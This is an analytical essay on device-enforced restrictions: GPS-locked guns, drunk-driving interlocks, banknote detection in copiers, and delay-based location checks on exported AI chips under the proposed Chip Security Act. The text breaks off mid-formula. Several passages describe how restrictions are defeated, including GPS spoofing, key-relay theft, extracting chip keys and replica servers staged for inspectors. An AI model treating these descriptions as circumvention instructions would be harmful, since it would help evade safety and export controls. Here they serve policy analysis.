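# Location-Based and Use-Based Device Restrictions: Whether They Can Work, and Whether Moral Objections to Them Depend on Cost

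## What are location-based and use-based device restrictions?

A location-based restriction is a limit built into a device that controls whether or how it works depending on where it is. A use-based restriction does this depending on what someone is doing with the device or the state of the person using it. For example, software that keeps a drone out of the airspace around an airport is a location-based restriction, and a system that stops a car from starting for a drunk driver is a use-based one. In both cases, the device's own hardware and software enforce the limit when someone uses the device, without an officer or court acting at that time. Engineers have designed similar limits for guns, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether governments should require them.

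A government might ban private ownership of handguns, make it a crime to carry one in a school, or require every new handgun to contain a lock that stops it from firing in a school.

The ban is a blunt restriction, meaning a rule that stops harmful and lawful uses alike. Guns are a hard case for blunt rules because the features that make a gun deadly in the wrong hands are the same ones that people want for self-defence, which is now the main reason Americans give for owning a gun. *Technologies of Violence* (Blocher and Buccafusco 2025) puts this overlap at the centre of the American gun debate. Robberies with guns are three times as likely to end in a death as robberies with knives, and a shopkeeper who keeps a pistol under the counter wants that same power. A rule that takes the gun away or makes it weaker therefore removes the benefit along with the harm.

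The law against carrying guns in schools is much narrower, and leaves hunters, target shooters and most homeowners alone. A targeted restriction is one that stops harmful uses and leaves nearly all lawful ones untouched. The carrying law does well at sparing lawful uses but less well at stopping harmful ones, because it works only on people who respect it or fear the penalty. John McHale, the chairman of the rifle maker TrackingPoint, complained in a December 2012 patent application, quoted by The Firearm Blog, that gun-free zones may keep lawful owners from carrying their weapons, but "a criminal may ignore such restrictions".

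McHale's application describes a lock that disables a gun's trigger within 1,000 feet of a school, on the grounds of a federal facility, or on the premises of a business that bans firearms. The European patent record for the invention, *Location-based small arms control system* (2015), describes it more simply as a controller that disables the trigger inside a "gun-restricted zone". Of the three rules for the handgun, the lock comes closest to being targeted, though how close depends on the details. A circle with a 1,000-foot radius covers about 72 acres, and in most towns it would include houses whose owners keep a handgun lawfully. Unless the designers made an exception, the lock would also disable the gun of a police officer who had come to stop an attack. Because the lock would prevent only firing, someone could still carry the gun into a classroom and threaten people with it, and they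 couldn't tell that the trigger was disabled.

A use-based lock for the same handgun would have to allow a shot in self-defence and prevent a murder, but it may have no way to tell the two apart. Drunk driving is an easier case because the law already defines it largely by blood-alcohol level. *The Perfect Non-Crime* (Michael Rich, 2012) describes the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a programme with US federal funding to develop equipment that automatically checks a driver's blood-alcohol level and keeps the car from starting if the level is over the legal limit.

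A third kind of restriction is by user. Mark Greene (2013), in *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies*, a report for the US National Institute of Justice, defines a "personalized firearm" as one with built-in components that let only one or more authorised users fire it. The gun might detect a radio tag in a ring on the owner's finger, or read a fingerprint on the grip. HDIAC's *Smart Gun Technology*, from a US defence information centre, covers both these guns and guns that use satellite or cellular positioning to prevent firing. A designer could put both checks in one weapon. A fingerprint reader stops a thief or a child, but not an owner who means to commit murder or suicide. A location lock stops the owner too, but only in places where it is set to block firing.

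A device restriction can be targeted if there is some way to tell harmful cases from lawful ones. Otherwise, a government that wants to stop the harm has only blunt rules to choose from. A similar choice arises in police searches. Garfinkel (2018), in a talk on surveillance, imagines an officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything else in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a bomb-sniffing dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. If the dog never made a mistake, the officer would learn whether the bag contained a bomb and nothing else that matters to the owner's privacy.

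### Sensing, verifying, enforcing

Every location-based or use-based restriction needs three steps. The device has to sense a fact, such as its position or the alcohol in a driver's blood. It then has to verify that fact by making sure nobody is fooling the sensor. Finally, it has to enforce the result by allowing or blocking use. Scientific American describes the same sequence in an ordinary door lock, where the key identifies the person, the pin tumblers authenticate the key, and the latch blocks entry. Electronic gun safety systems also need all three steps in some form.

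Sensing and verifying can fail separately, though Greene's description of smart guns treats them as one step, in which an authentication mechanism drives a blocking mechanism. Greene points out that a thief who steals the owner's ring along with the gun can fire it. In that case the gun's reader has sensed the ring correctly, and the mistake is in inferring that the person wearing it is the owner.

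*Location-based firearm discharge prevention*, an American patent applied for in 2000, describes in detail a gun that contains a GPS receiver, a small processor, a battery, two kinds of memory and an electrically driven trigger lock. When the user presses a button on the stock or handle, the processor reads the gun's position from the receiver and compares it with a stored list of excluded regions. A region can be a circle around a point or any other shape. If the gun is outside all the regions, the processor releases the trigger. Otherwise the trigger stays locked, as it is by default. The list can instead contain permitted places, so that the gun fires only there. One variant adds an electronic compass so that the gun fires at a given spot only when it points in certain directions, which brings the restriction slightly closer to a use-based one.

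Whether the gun is locked or unlocked by default matters as much as where it is restricted. In this design, a dead battery or a damaged controller leaves the gun unable to fire. Engineers say that a system like this fails closed, because it stops working when it cannot complete its check. The patent also allows for a trigger that is unlocked by default. That gun would fail open, so anyone who disabled the electronics would have an ordinary firearm. The choice is not really a technical one, because failing closed protects the school, while failing open protects an owner who needs the gun when the battery is dead.

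The design does little to verify the gun's location. A password protects the settings, and the lock is hard to reach, but the main routine compares the GPS reading with its map of zones without first checking that the reading is genuine. Someone who could feed the receiver false signals could therefore make a gun in a classroom register as being on a farm. McHale's later system would download its list of zones from a central database, perhaps one maintained by the federal firearms bureau. Any errors in that list would also lead the gun to apply the wrong restrictions.

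### False refusals and missed refusals

A restriction can go wrong in two directions. A false refusal is a case in which the device refuses a lawful use. A missed refusal is a case in which it permits a use that it was meant to stop. Greene sets out the possibilities for a gun as four results of pulling the trigger: the gun fires and should, it fires and should not, it stays silent and should, or it stays silent when it ought to have fired. (Greene counts firing as the positive result, so a false refusal appears there as a "false negative".)

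Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a gun's position reading is sometimes off by 30 metres. Extending the excluded region 30 metres beyond the school grounds will catch nearly every gun on the premises, but will also disable guns in the houses across the road. A tighter boundary avoids disabling the neighbours' guns but misses some guns near the fence. Greene suggests plotting the two error rates against each other, as engineers do for other detection systems, so that buyers could compare guns. A better sensor allows fewer errors of both types.

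The relative seriousness of the two errors depends on the device. A phone that wrongly blocks a photograph is a nuisance. When Sandia National Laboratories surveyed American police officers about smart guns for a 1996 report, they raised concerns about reliability almost three times as often as any other kind, according to Greene, and their underlying fear was that a gun would fail when a life depended on it.

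False refusals can come from the rule itself as well as from sensor error, as Rich explains in the law review article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* A device could enforce a speed limit almost exactly, but the limit only roughly tracks the real harm, which is unsafe driving, and some people can exceed it safely. Most criminal prohibitions are less precise. They depend on what the person intended, or on circumstances that no instrument can measure perfectly, so the designer has to substitute something measurable and accept that the device will stop too much, too little, or both. For the handgun, "inside a school" is a substitute for "about to hurt someone at a school", and even a perfect GPS receiver would not make it a more accurate one.

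### Prevention and deterrence

The ban on handguns and the law against carrying them in schools both work mainly by threat, while the lock involves no threat. Rich describes this as the difference between telling people that they "shouldn't" do something and arranging matters so that they "can't". Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for government action that aims to make a crime effectively impossible to commit.

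Such a structure has three defining features. The government imposes it, whereas a homeowner who puts bars on the windows is taking a private precaution. It aims to make the offence practically impossible, not just unwise. It applies to everyone, without any finding that a particular person is guilty or likely to offend.

Rich explains practical impossibility with the example of a red light. If a camera photographs every car that runs the light, every offender will be fined. This is still deterrence, because drivers remain free to run the light and pay the fine. An impossibility structure would be a rule that all cars carry a device that senses the red light and applies the brakes. It does not try to change the driver's mind, and its success is measured by how many cars stop. Ryan Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, credits Jonathan Zittrain and other scholars with a similar distinction between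 measures that make punishment more likely, such as traffic-light cameras, and measures that make the conduct itself harder, such as speed bumps. Calo also gives the example of New York City bolting its litter baskets to the pavement after a wave of thefts, which was novel enough at the time to make the front page of the *New York Times*.

General application is one mark of an impossibility structure. A court may order a convicted drunk driver to fit an ignition interlock, which keeps the car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Rich counts this as traditional crime control, because the conviction justifies limiting that driver's liberty. A mandate to put an interlock in every new car is an impossibility structure, and it needs a different justification because most of the drivers it binds have done nothing wrong.

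So a device restriction need not be an impossibility structure. The owner of the gun in the 2000 design can program it not to fire at home, a private choice that might suit someone who keeps a rifle only for hunting. But the design also has a read-only memory that the owner cannot change, in which a manufacturer or a government agency could set regions where the gun will not fire, such as schools or whole cities. If the law required that memory in every gun, the same trigger lock would have all three of Rich's marks of an impossibility structure.

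Rich reports that another legal scholar, Danny Rosenthal, doubts this is a difference in kind. In Rosenthal's view, impossibility structures are only a more effective version of measures that make crime harder, like the steering-column lock that deters car thieves. Rich answers that such measures still work on the offender's reasoning, by making the crime less attractive, while an impossibility structure bypasses that reasoning. This seems right about what the two kinds of measure aim to do, but it is less secure about their results. Someone with tools and patience can defeat an interlock as well as a steering lock, so for that person the interlock only makes the crime harder.

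### The cost-tracking claim

Rich then weighs such structures by their benefits and their costs, which range from money to privacy and autonomy. The cost-tracking claim is more ambitious. It holds that moral objections to a restriction rise and fall with the costs of achieving it, rather than resting on fixed principles. On this view, someone who says that the state has no business deciding where a gun may fire is responding, perhaps without noticing it, to the lawful uses that existing rules would sacrifice, along with the searches and the expense. If those costs disappeared, the objection should fade. *Uncoupling Cost and Benefit* (2023), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the general mechanism. Effective contraception separated sex from most of the risk of unwanted pregnancy, and strict norms of chastity weakened. Attitudes can also reverse. The maker of OxyContin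 promised pain relief with little risk of addiction, and by the essay's admittedly speculative account, disapproval of the drug returned when the promise failed. Garfinkel makes the related point that arguments about surveillance often assume that analysing data means collecting it. Police looking for a phone that was near three robbed banks once had to gather tens of thousands of people's records. Cryptographic methods can now give them just the names that appear in all three sets of records.

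If the claim is true, a legislature that rejects the school lock because it would disable guns in nearby homes would have to reconsider if someone built a more accurate one. Opponents who want the lock rejected permanently would need an objection that applies even to a lock that never blocks a lawful shot. Supporters would do better to spend less effort on persuasion and more on improving the sensors. If the claim is false, some people will still object however good the lock becomes.

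## Can a device prove where it is?

Better sensors alone would not make location-based restrictions work, because the person holding the device often has the most reason to falsify its position. A device can measure its position accurately and still be unable to prove it to someone who distrusts the owner. A hunter who programs a rifle not to fire at home needs only an accurate reading, since the hunter gains nothing by falsifying it. A government that wants every rifle to lock inside schools needs proof, because some owners will want to defeat the lock and can keep the rifle on a workbench for as long as that takes.

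In a gun, the whole check happens inside the weapon, between the position sensor and the trigger lock. In other cases, the device has to prove its location to someone thousands of kilometres away. For example, an American official might want to know whether a computer chip that a US company sold to a firm in Malaysia is still there, when the only people who can see the chip are the ones the official suspects of smuggling it.

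### Satellites and beacons

Each satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) orbits about 20,000 km above the Earth and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the ground notes when the broadcast arrives. Radio waves cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a broadcast that took 70 milliseconds has come 21,000 km, and the receiver must lie somewhere on a sphere of that radius around the satellite. Three such spheres would fix its position if its clock were perfect. In practice the clock is wrong by some unknown amount, so the receiver uses at least four satellites and solves one equation for each:

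measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

Four equations are enough to find the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. Under an open sky, the calculated position is usually right to within a few metres.

The civilian GPS signal has long carried no digital signature, and its format is public, so anyone with the right equipment can broadcast a convincing copy. The real signals are very weak at ground level, and a receiver will often lock on to a stronger counterfeit. The forger can choose the position the receiver calculates by sending each counterfeit slightly early or late. A shift of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres.

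An owner can fool their own device more easily than an outsider can. They can disconnect the antenna and feed in false signals through a cable, or change the software that reports the location. Either method would work on the gun in the 2000 patent. Covering the antenna with foil is even easier, but it works only if the gun still fires without a signal.

Since 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a service that authenticates the data it broadcasts. Each satellite follows its data with a short code computed from the data and a secret key, and broadcasts the key about half a minute later. The receiver uses the key to recompute the code and check that it matches, and also checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operators have vouched for with a digital signature. A forger would need the key before its release to make false data pass these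 checks.

The service does not stop a forger from recording the real broadcasts and replaying them a moment later. The codes will still match, but the receiver will calculate the wrong position because it works from arrival times. A receiver can be designed to check for signs of replay, such as a sudden jump in its clock error. This makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

Galileo's codes also do little to help an owner prove a device's location to a distant official. Every receiver in view of a satellite gets the same data, so having a copy is almost no evidence of where a particular device was. The signals' arrival times would show where it was, but only the device measured them, and the official cannot check them independently.

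A building such as a school could instead have a small radio transmitter at each entrance, and the law could require guns to lock whenever they detect its signal. Such beacons work indoors and mark a boundary more exactly than satellites do, but wrapping a gun in foil would block the signal. If the gun fired only near a beacon in the owner's house, blocking the signal would keep it locked, but someone could relay the beacon's signal to a transmitter beside the gun. Thieves already do this with cars that unlock when the key is nearby, using a pair of radios to carry the signal from a key inside the house.

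Neighbouring machines can also serve as beacons for one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a scheme in which the systems sold to one customer keep checking that they are still together. To move one without raising an alarm, someone would have to move the whole group. The check reveals a missing machine but not the group's location.

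### Timing a reply

Delay-based verification relies on the fact that relaying a signal takes time. The manufacturer gives each device a private key, a secret number for signing messages, and keeps the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Later, a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the device a random number. The device signs the number and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement that proves a device's identity or what software it runs. Because the server sends a different number each time, nobody can prepare a reply in advance.

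The elapsed time limits how far away the device can be. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km in total, so the device is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because signing the number and passing through equipment along the route use up some of that time, and cables seldom run straight. The server's operators can ignore these delays, since they only mean that the device is closer than the calculated limit.

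Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the Chinese mainland is farther, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is in neither place. A chip that takes 25 milliseconds could be anywhere within 2,500 km. That circle includes Hainan and most of Southeast Asia, so the result doesn't show whether the chip is in China. Operators can narrow the area by using several servers, since the chip must be inside every circle.

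An owner can easily delay the reply by holding it back or sending it along a roundabout route, but this only widens the circle in which the chip could be. Adding delay can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, and so outside China, but it can never prove that a chip is in China, because a slow reply might come from a smuggled chip or from a bad connection. If chips shut themselves down after a failed check, any bad connection could disable a chip that had not been smuggled.

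Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an owner could also make a chip seem closer than it is by sending its replies over private fibre or other fast links. This works if the operators assume ordinary internet speeds and detours when they convert time into distance, but private fibre gives the owner no advantage if they assume the full speed of light in fibre and a straight route. A radio link would still help a little, because radio waves travel through air 50% faster than light travels through ordinary fibre. Cautious operators could allow for that by using 300 km per millisecond, which raises the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km.

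An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the measurements directly, as Avellar and Grunewald also point out, so who controls the servers matters as much as whether the private key stays inside the device. An owner who extracted the key could copy it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer every challenge on time while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. The server would then calculate an accurate limit on the location of the cheap computer, not the chip.

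### Tracking AI chips

The most developed plans for this method concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, and smugglers evade the rules on a large scale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China.

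GPS is poorly suited to verifying where AI chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals can be forged and often cannot get through the walls of data centres. Delay-based checks suit chips much better, because data centres already have fast network connections and modern AI chips already contain signing keys. These checks are also precise enough for export controls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concedes that timing is much less precise than GPS but argues that export officials do not need a street address. In 2025, CNAS, another think tank, recommended software with which a chip's owner could prove that the chip is not in China, and timing can establish this.

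Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as its landmarks, so a full system might not need a dedicated network. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, at less than $1 million. They estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches an earlier IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Spread over only 100,000 chips, the higher figure is $125 a year for each chip, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

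Those figures all trace back to IAPS, which has argued for stronger enforcement of the export rules, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also leave out the cost of the investigators who would follow up on failed checks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at the same question and described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

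Avellar and Grunewald compare six ways to check a chip's location, including timing, and estimate that all of them could be in use within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Forged papers and shell companies |
| On-site inspections | High | High labour cost; staged equipment |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Synthetic video |
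| Video walkthroughs that an auditor directs | Medium | Synthetic video |
| Random requests to send in a chip | High | Swapped serial numbers; extra work for embassies |
| Delay-based verification | High | No view of a chip before someone installs it |

The Super Micro case shows how a determined smuggler might beat physical inspection, even though it sounds like the safest of these methods. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China. They allegedly replaced them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and request a signed reply, which combines the inspection with the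 cryptographic check.

Random requests would give a chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had sent the chip to China would struggle to get it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden on honest owners would be small, because data centres already remove faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year.

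CSET is less keen on mail-in inspections. It judged the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that timed checks were more robust than mail-in or video inspections. It prefers a central network of timed checks, with physical inspections to investigate anything suspicious. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for keeping a record of where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, an official who learned that a chip was in Thailand would not know whether it belonged there.

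The largest gap in the timing method comes early in a chip's life, because a chip in a crate cannot answer a challenge. The method gives no warning while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. Officials would notice only that a batch of chips had never come online. By then the chips could be running in China with no connection to any landmark server. This is why CSET describes the benefit as leads for investigators and extra costs for smugglers. CSET also says that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have given too little attention.

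Leads are useful only if someone follows them up, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the small US agency that enforces the export rules, has outdated technology and too few staff. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would be enough, so they favour methods that exporters or outside auditors could carry out.

### Identifying a chip without a key

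The keys in today's AI chips may not be safe from a wealthy smuggler. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design Confidential Compute, the system that holds the keys, to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker might read a key out of the hardware with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, which would defeat the location check for that one chip.

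Tee and Happel propose to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which an owner cannot copy out as easily as a number. Their program makes the many processing units on a GPU race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The differences affect which unit wins each race, so the record of winners serves as a fingerprint. The program also takes a random number, called a seed, which changes the conditions of the race. Before a chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later the server would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the record. It would use each seed only once, so an owner could not store old answers and replay them.

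They tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They stored eight of the ten fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 97.3 to 99.5 per cent). When they ran the program twice and kept the better match, they identified every chip correctly.

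Picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking one out of the hundreds of thousands that a real system would cover. Tee and Happel say a larger system would probably need more fingerprints from each chip. They also have not shown that a fingerprint stays the same after someone ships the chip, switches it off and on, or runs it at a different temperature.

Timing may be a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and every millisecond an owner saves lets them hide the chip another 100 km away. Someone who made the program run 1 per cent faster without changing the fingerprint would save 29 milliseconds and could move the chip 2,900 km. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running a chip above its rated speed, as one way to save time. For now, the method might help an inspector confirm which chip is in a server, but it could not reliably show which country the chip is in.

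### The Chip Security Act

The political argument over chip tracking has centred on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to act and accepts several kinds of mechanism, including "periodic on-site audits" as an alternative to timed checks. Rehman objects that these audits could be announced in advance, so a smuggler could prepare for them, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

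The bill would not create a full location-based restriction, because a smuggled chip would still work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill covers sensing and verifying, and leaves enforcement to officials. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described an earlier plan by Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

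The committee passed the bill unanimously. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures to Congress's annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December. The negotiated text released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to hold a final vote.

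Most public opposition to chip tracking concerns whether it can work and what it would cost. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, joined other trade groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before it legislated. In their letter, quoted by Transformer, the groups said the requirements could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". In March 2026 the association went further and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* also argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers, often in complicated facilities, where a location means little without context.

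Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, was telling him something different in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing but responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's word alone would not settle the matter, because he cosponsors the bill and has an interest in making it look practical.

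But Nvidia's own products support him. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had built optional software that could use communication delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia announced the tool, called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

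After that announcement it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it is still reasonable to doubt that they will stop much smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A user in China can also rent time on a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and a location check will show that the chip is where it should be. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026 to deal with that problem.

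Both sides have money or influence at stake. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing the trust of overseas customers, who might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, recommends timed checks as the main way to monitor exported chips, and GeoComply sells location-verification services.

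Few of the objections are moral. Nvidia came closest in August 2025, when it rejected backdoors (hidden ways into a device) and kill switches in any form. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company called them permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. This objection depends on the risk that criminals would misuse the mechanism, though it sounds like a fixed principle. It also doesn't apply to timing a signed reply, which requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. A privacy objection would be fairly weak too, because a timed check places a chip within a circle that may be hundreds of kilometres wide and does not expose the data the chip is processing.

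China, by contrast, objects to the purpose of the checks. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible tracking features in its H20 chips, and Beijing has since denounced the American bills as a threat to global supply chains. Making the checks cheaper and more accurate would not answer this objection and would probably strengthen it, since better checks would do more to keep the chips out of China. The cost-tracking claim is about objections to how a restriction is achieved, so it mostly doesn't apply to people who oppose the restriction's purpose.

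The timing of Nvidia's change of position does not fit the claim. IAPS had judged the checks cheap and feasible in 2024, but Nvidia was still declining to endorse the bill a year later. It made the tool compulsory for some customers three days before Huang was due to testify in the Senate. Congress was close to acting anyway by then, and the political risk of refusing had changed more than the price of the checks.

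A reseller's comments test the cost-tracking claim slightly better. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new Commerce Department rules, which require licences for exports to Malaysia and four other countries, could end up "vilifying an entire region". He said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. This is partly a complaint about fairness, and it would apply even if no chip were ever refused. But he also said he was "all for it" if the rules helped get chips to the right people, and that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers win approval. His moral complaint seems to weaken as the commercial benefit grows, as the claim predicts,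 but he is one salesman and the benefit would go partly to his own company.

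## Can a device tell what it is being used for?

A device can measure its position accurately without detecting what its owner is doing there. A use-based restriction has to detect the use, and some uses are much easier to detect than others. A photocopier can recognise a banknote by a mark printed on it. A car that blocks drunk drivers has to measure the alcohol in their breath or blood. A 3D printer that won't print gun parts has to infer an object's function from its shape. A gun that allowed self-defence but prevented murder would have to determine why someone was pulling the trigger.

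### Banknotes

Many banknotes carry small circles in a fixed arrangement. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, calls them OMRON rings and says that most modern photocopiers, scanners and printers check for them in firmware, then stop or distort the copy. The method suits banknotes because the central bank that wants the restriction also designs the note, so it can choose a pattern that a cheap processor detects easily and that almost never appears by chance in other photos or documents.

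Few error rates for banknote detection are public, so it is hard to say how often a copier misses a note. It is easier to find false refusals caused by the rule itself. American law allows one-sided colour copies of banknotes that are much smaller or larger than the originals, such as for use in a textbook. A copier that stops whenever it finds the circles will block the textbook designer as well as the counterfeiter, because it has no information about what the copy is for. This causes little trouble, since few people need to copy banknotes and those who do lose only some time.

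### Alcohol in the breath

Drivers carry no such mark, so a sensor has to measure their alcohol level and compare it with a limit. The ignition interlocks in convicted drunk drivers' cars already do this, using a mouthpiece. The count in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) comes from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigns for interlocks.

Congress wants something less intrusive for ordinary drivers. A 2021 law told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require equipment in new cars that passively detects impairment, which the agency takes to mean without any action by the people in the car. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, found no system in production that could passively measure alcohol at the legal limit of 0.08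 per cent.

The leading candidate is the breath sensor from DADSS, the federally funded programme that Rich described in 2012. The difficulty is that a driver's breath mixes with the air in the car before it reaches the sensor, so the sensor has to work out how much the air has diluted it. It does this by using infrared light to measure carbon dioxide as well as alcohol. Air from deep in the lungs is about 5 per cent carbon dioxide, while ordinary air contains very little, so

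alcohol in deep-lung air ≈ alcohol measured × (5% ÷ carbon dioxide measured)

If the sensor measures 0.5 per cent carbon dioxide, the breath has mixed with about nine times its own volume of air, and the software multiplies the alcohol reading by ten.

The software then has to convert breath alcohol into blood alcohol. Like other American breath testers, it assumes that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of deep-lung air. According to Lukas, Allen, Pirooz and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles*, the true ratio can range from 1,128 to 2,989. Even a sensor that measured breath perfectly could misjudge drivers near these extremes. A driver with the lowest ratio would fail a 0.08 test with a blood-alcohol level of only 0.043 per cent, while a driver with the highest could pass with 0.11 per cent.

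Lukas and colleagues tested the sensor on 70 volunteers over 187 days of drinking in a laboratory. They paired 9,163 breath readings with blood samples taken within three minutes and found a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two measures rose and fell exactly together. This is a strong result for a sensor without a mouthpiece. But the readings ran from zero to 0.22 per cent, nearly three times the legal limit, and a sensor can achieve a high correlation over such a wide range by separating sober people from very drunk ones. The correlation does not measure how often the sensor would wrongly place someone with 0.07 per cent over the limit or someone with 0.09 per cent under it, which a car maker needs to know. NHTSA's report says that detection technology still has an "unacceptably high" error rate around the limit.

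Conditions in the laboratory were also easier than they would be in a car. The volunteers sat in a recliner and breathed towards the sensor when staff told them to, whereas a driver might face away from it or have drunk passengers. Alcohol left in the mouth raises readings for 15 to 20 minutes after a drink, so a car could refuse a nearly sober person who had just finished a glass of wine. Drivers' own judgement is a poor alternative, though, since nearly 30 per cent of the volunteers said they felt safe to drive when they were over the limit.

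DADSS expects to finish a fully passive version around the end of 2026 and to start licensing it to car makers in early 2027. It was also developing a touch sensor, but suspended that work in April 2025 because its funding was late. The touch sensor shines infrared light into the skin and, according to an earlier NHTSA report, estimates blood alcohol from the tissue of a fingertip, which would avoid the problem of diluted breath. Camera systems can also use software to look for signs of drunkenness in a driver's eyes, face and steering. NHTSA's 2026 report found that most of the camera systems now in cars are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. The agency had still not issued a rule in late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion column critical of the mandate.

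### Why a good sensor can be wrong half the time

Even an accurate sensor will produce many false refusals if nearly all drivers are sober. Suppose that one driver in a thousand is impaired, and that a sensor catches 95 per cent of impaired drivers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A million trips then include 1,000 impaired drivers and 999,000 others. The sensor makes 950 correct refusals and 999 false ones, so a driver whose car won't start is slightly more likely to be under the limit than over it. In general,

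share of refusals that are correct = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

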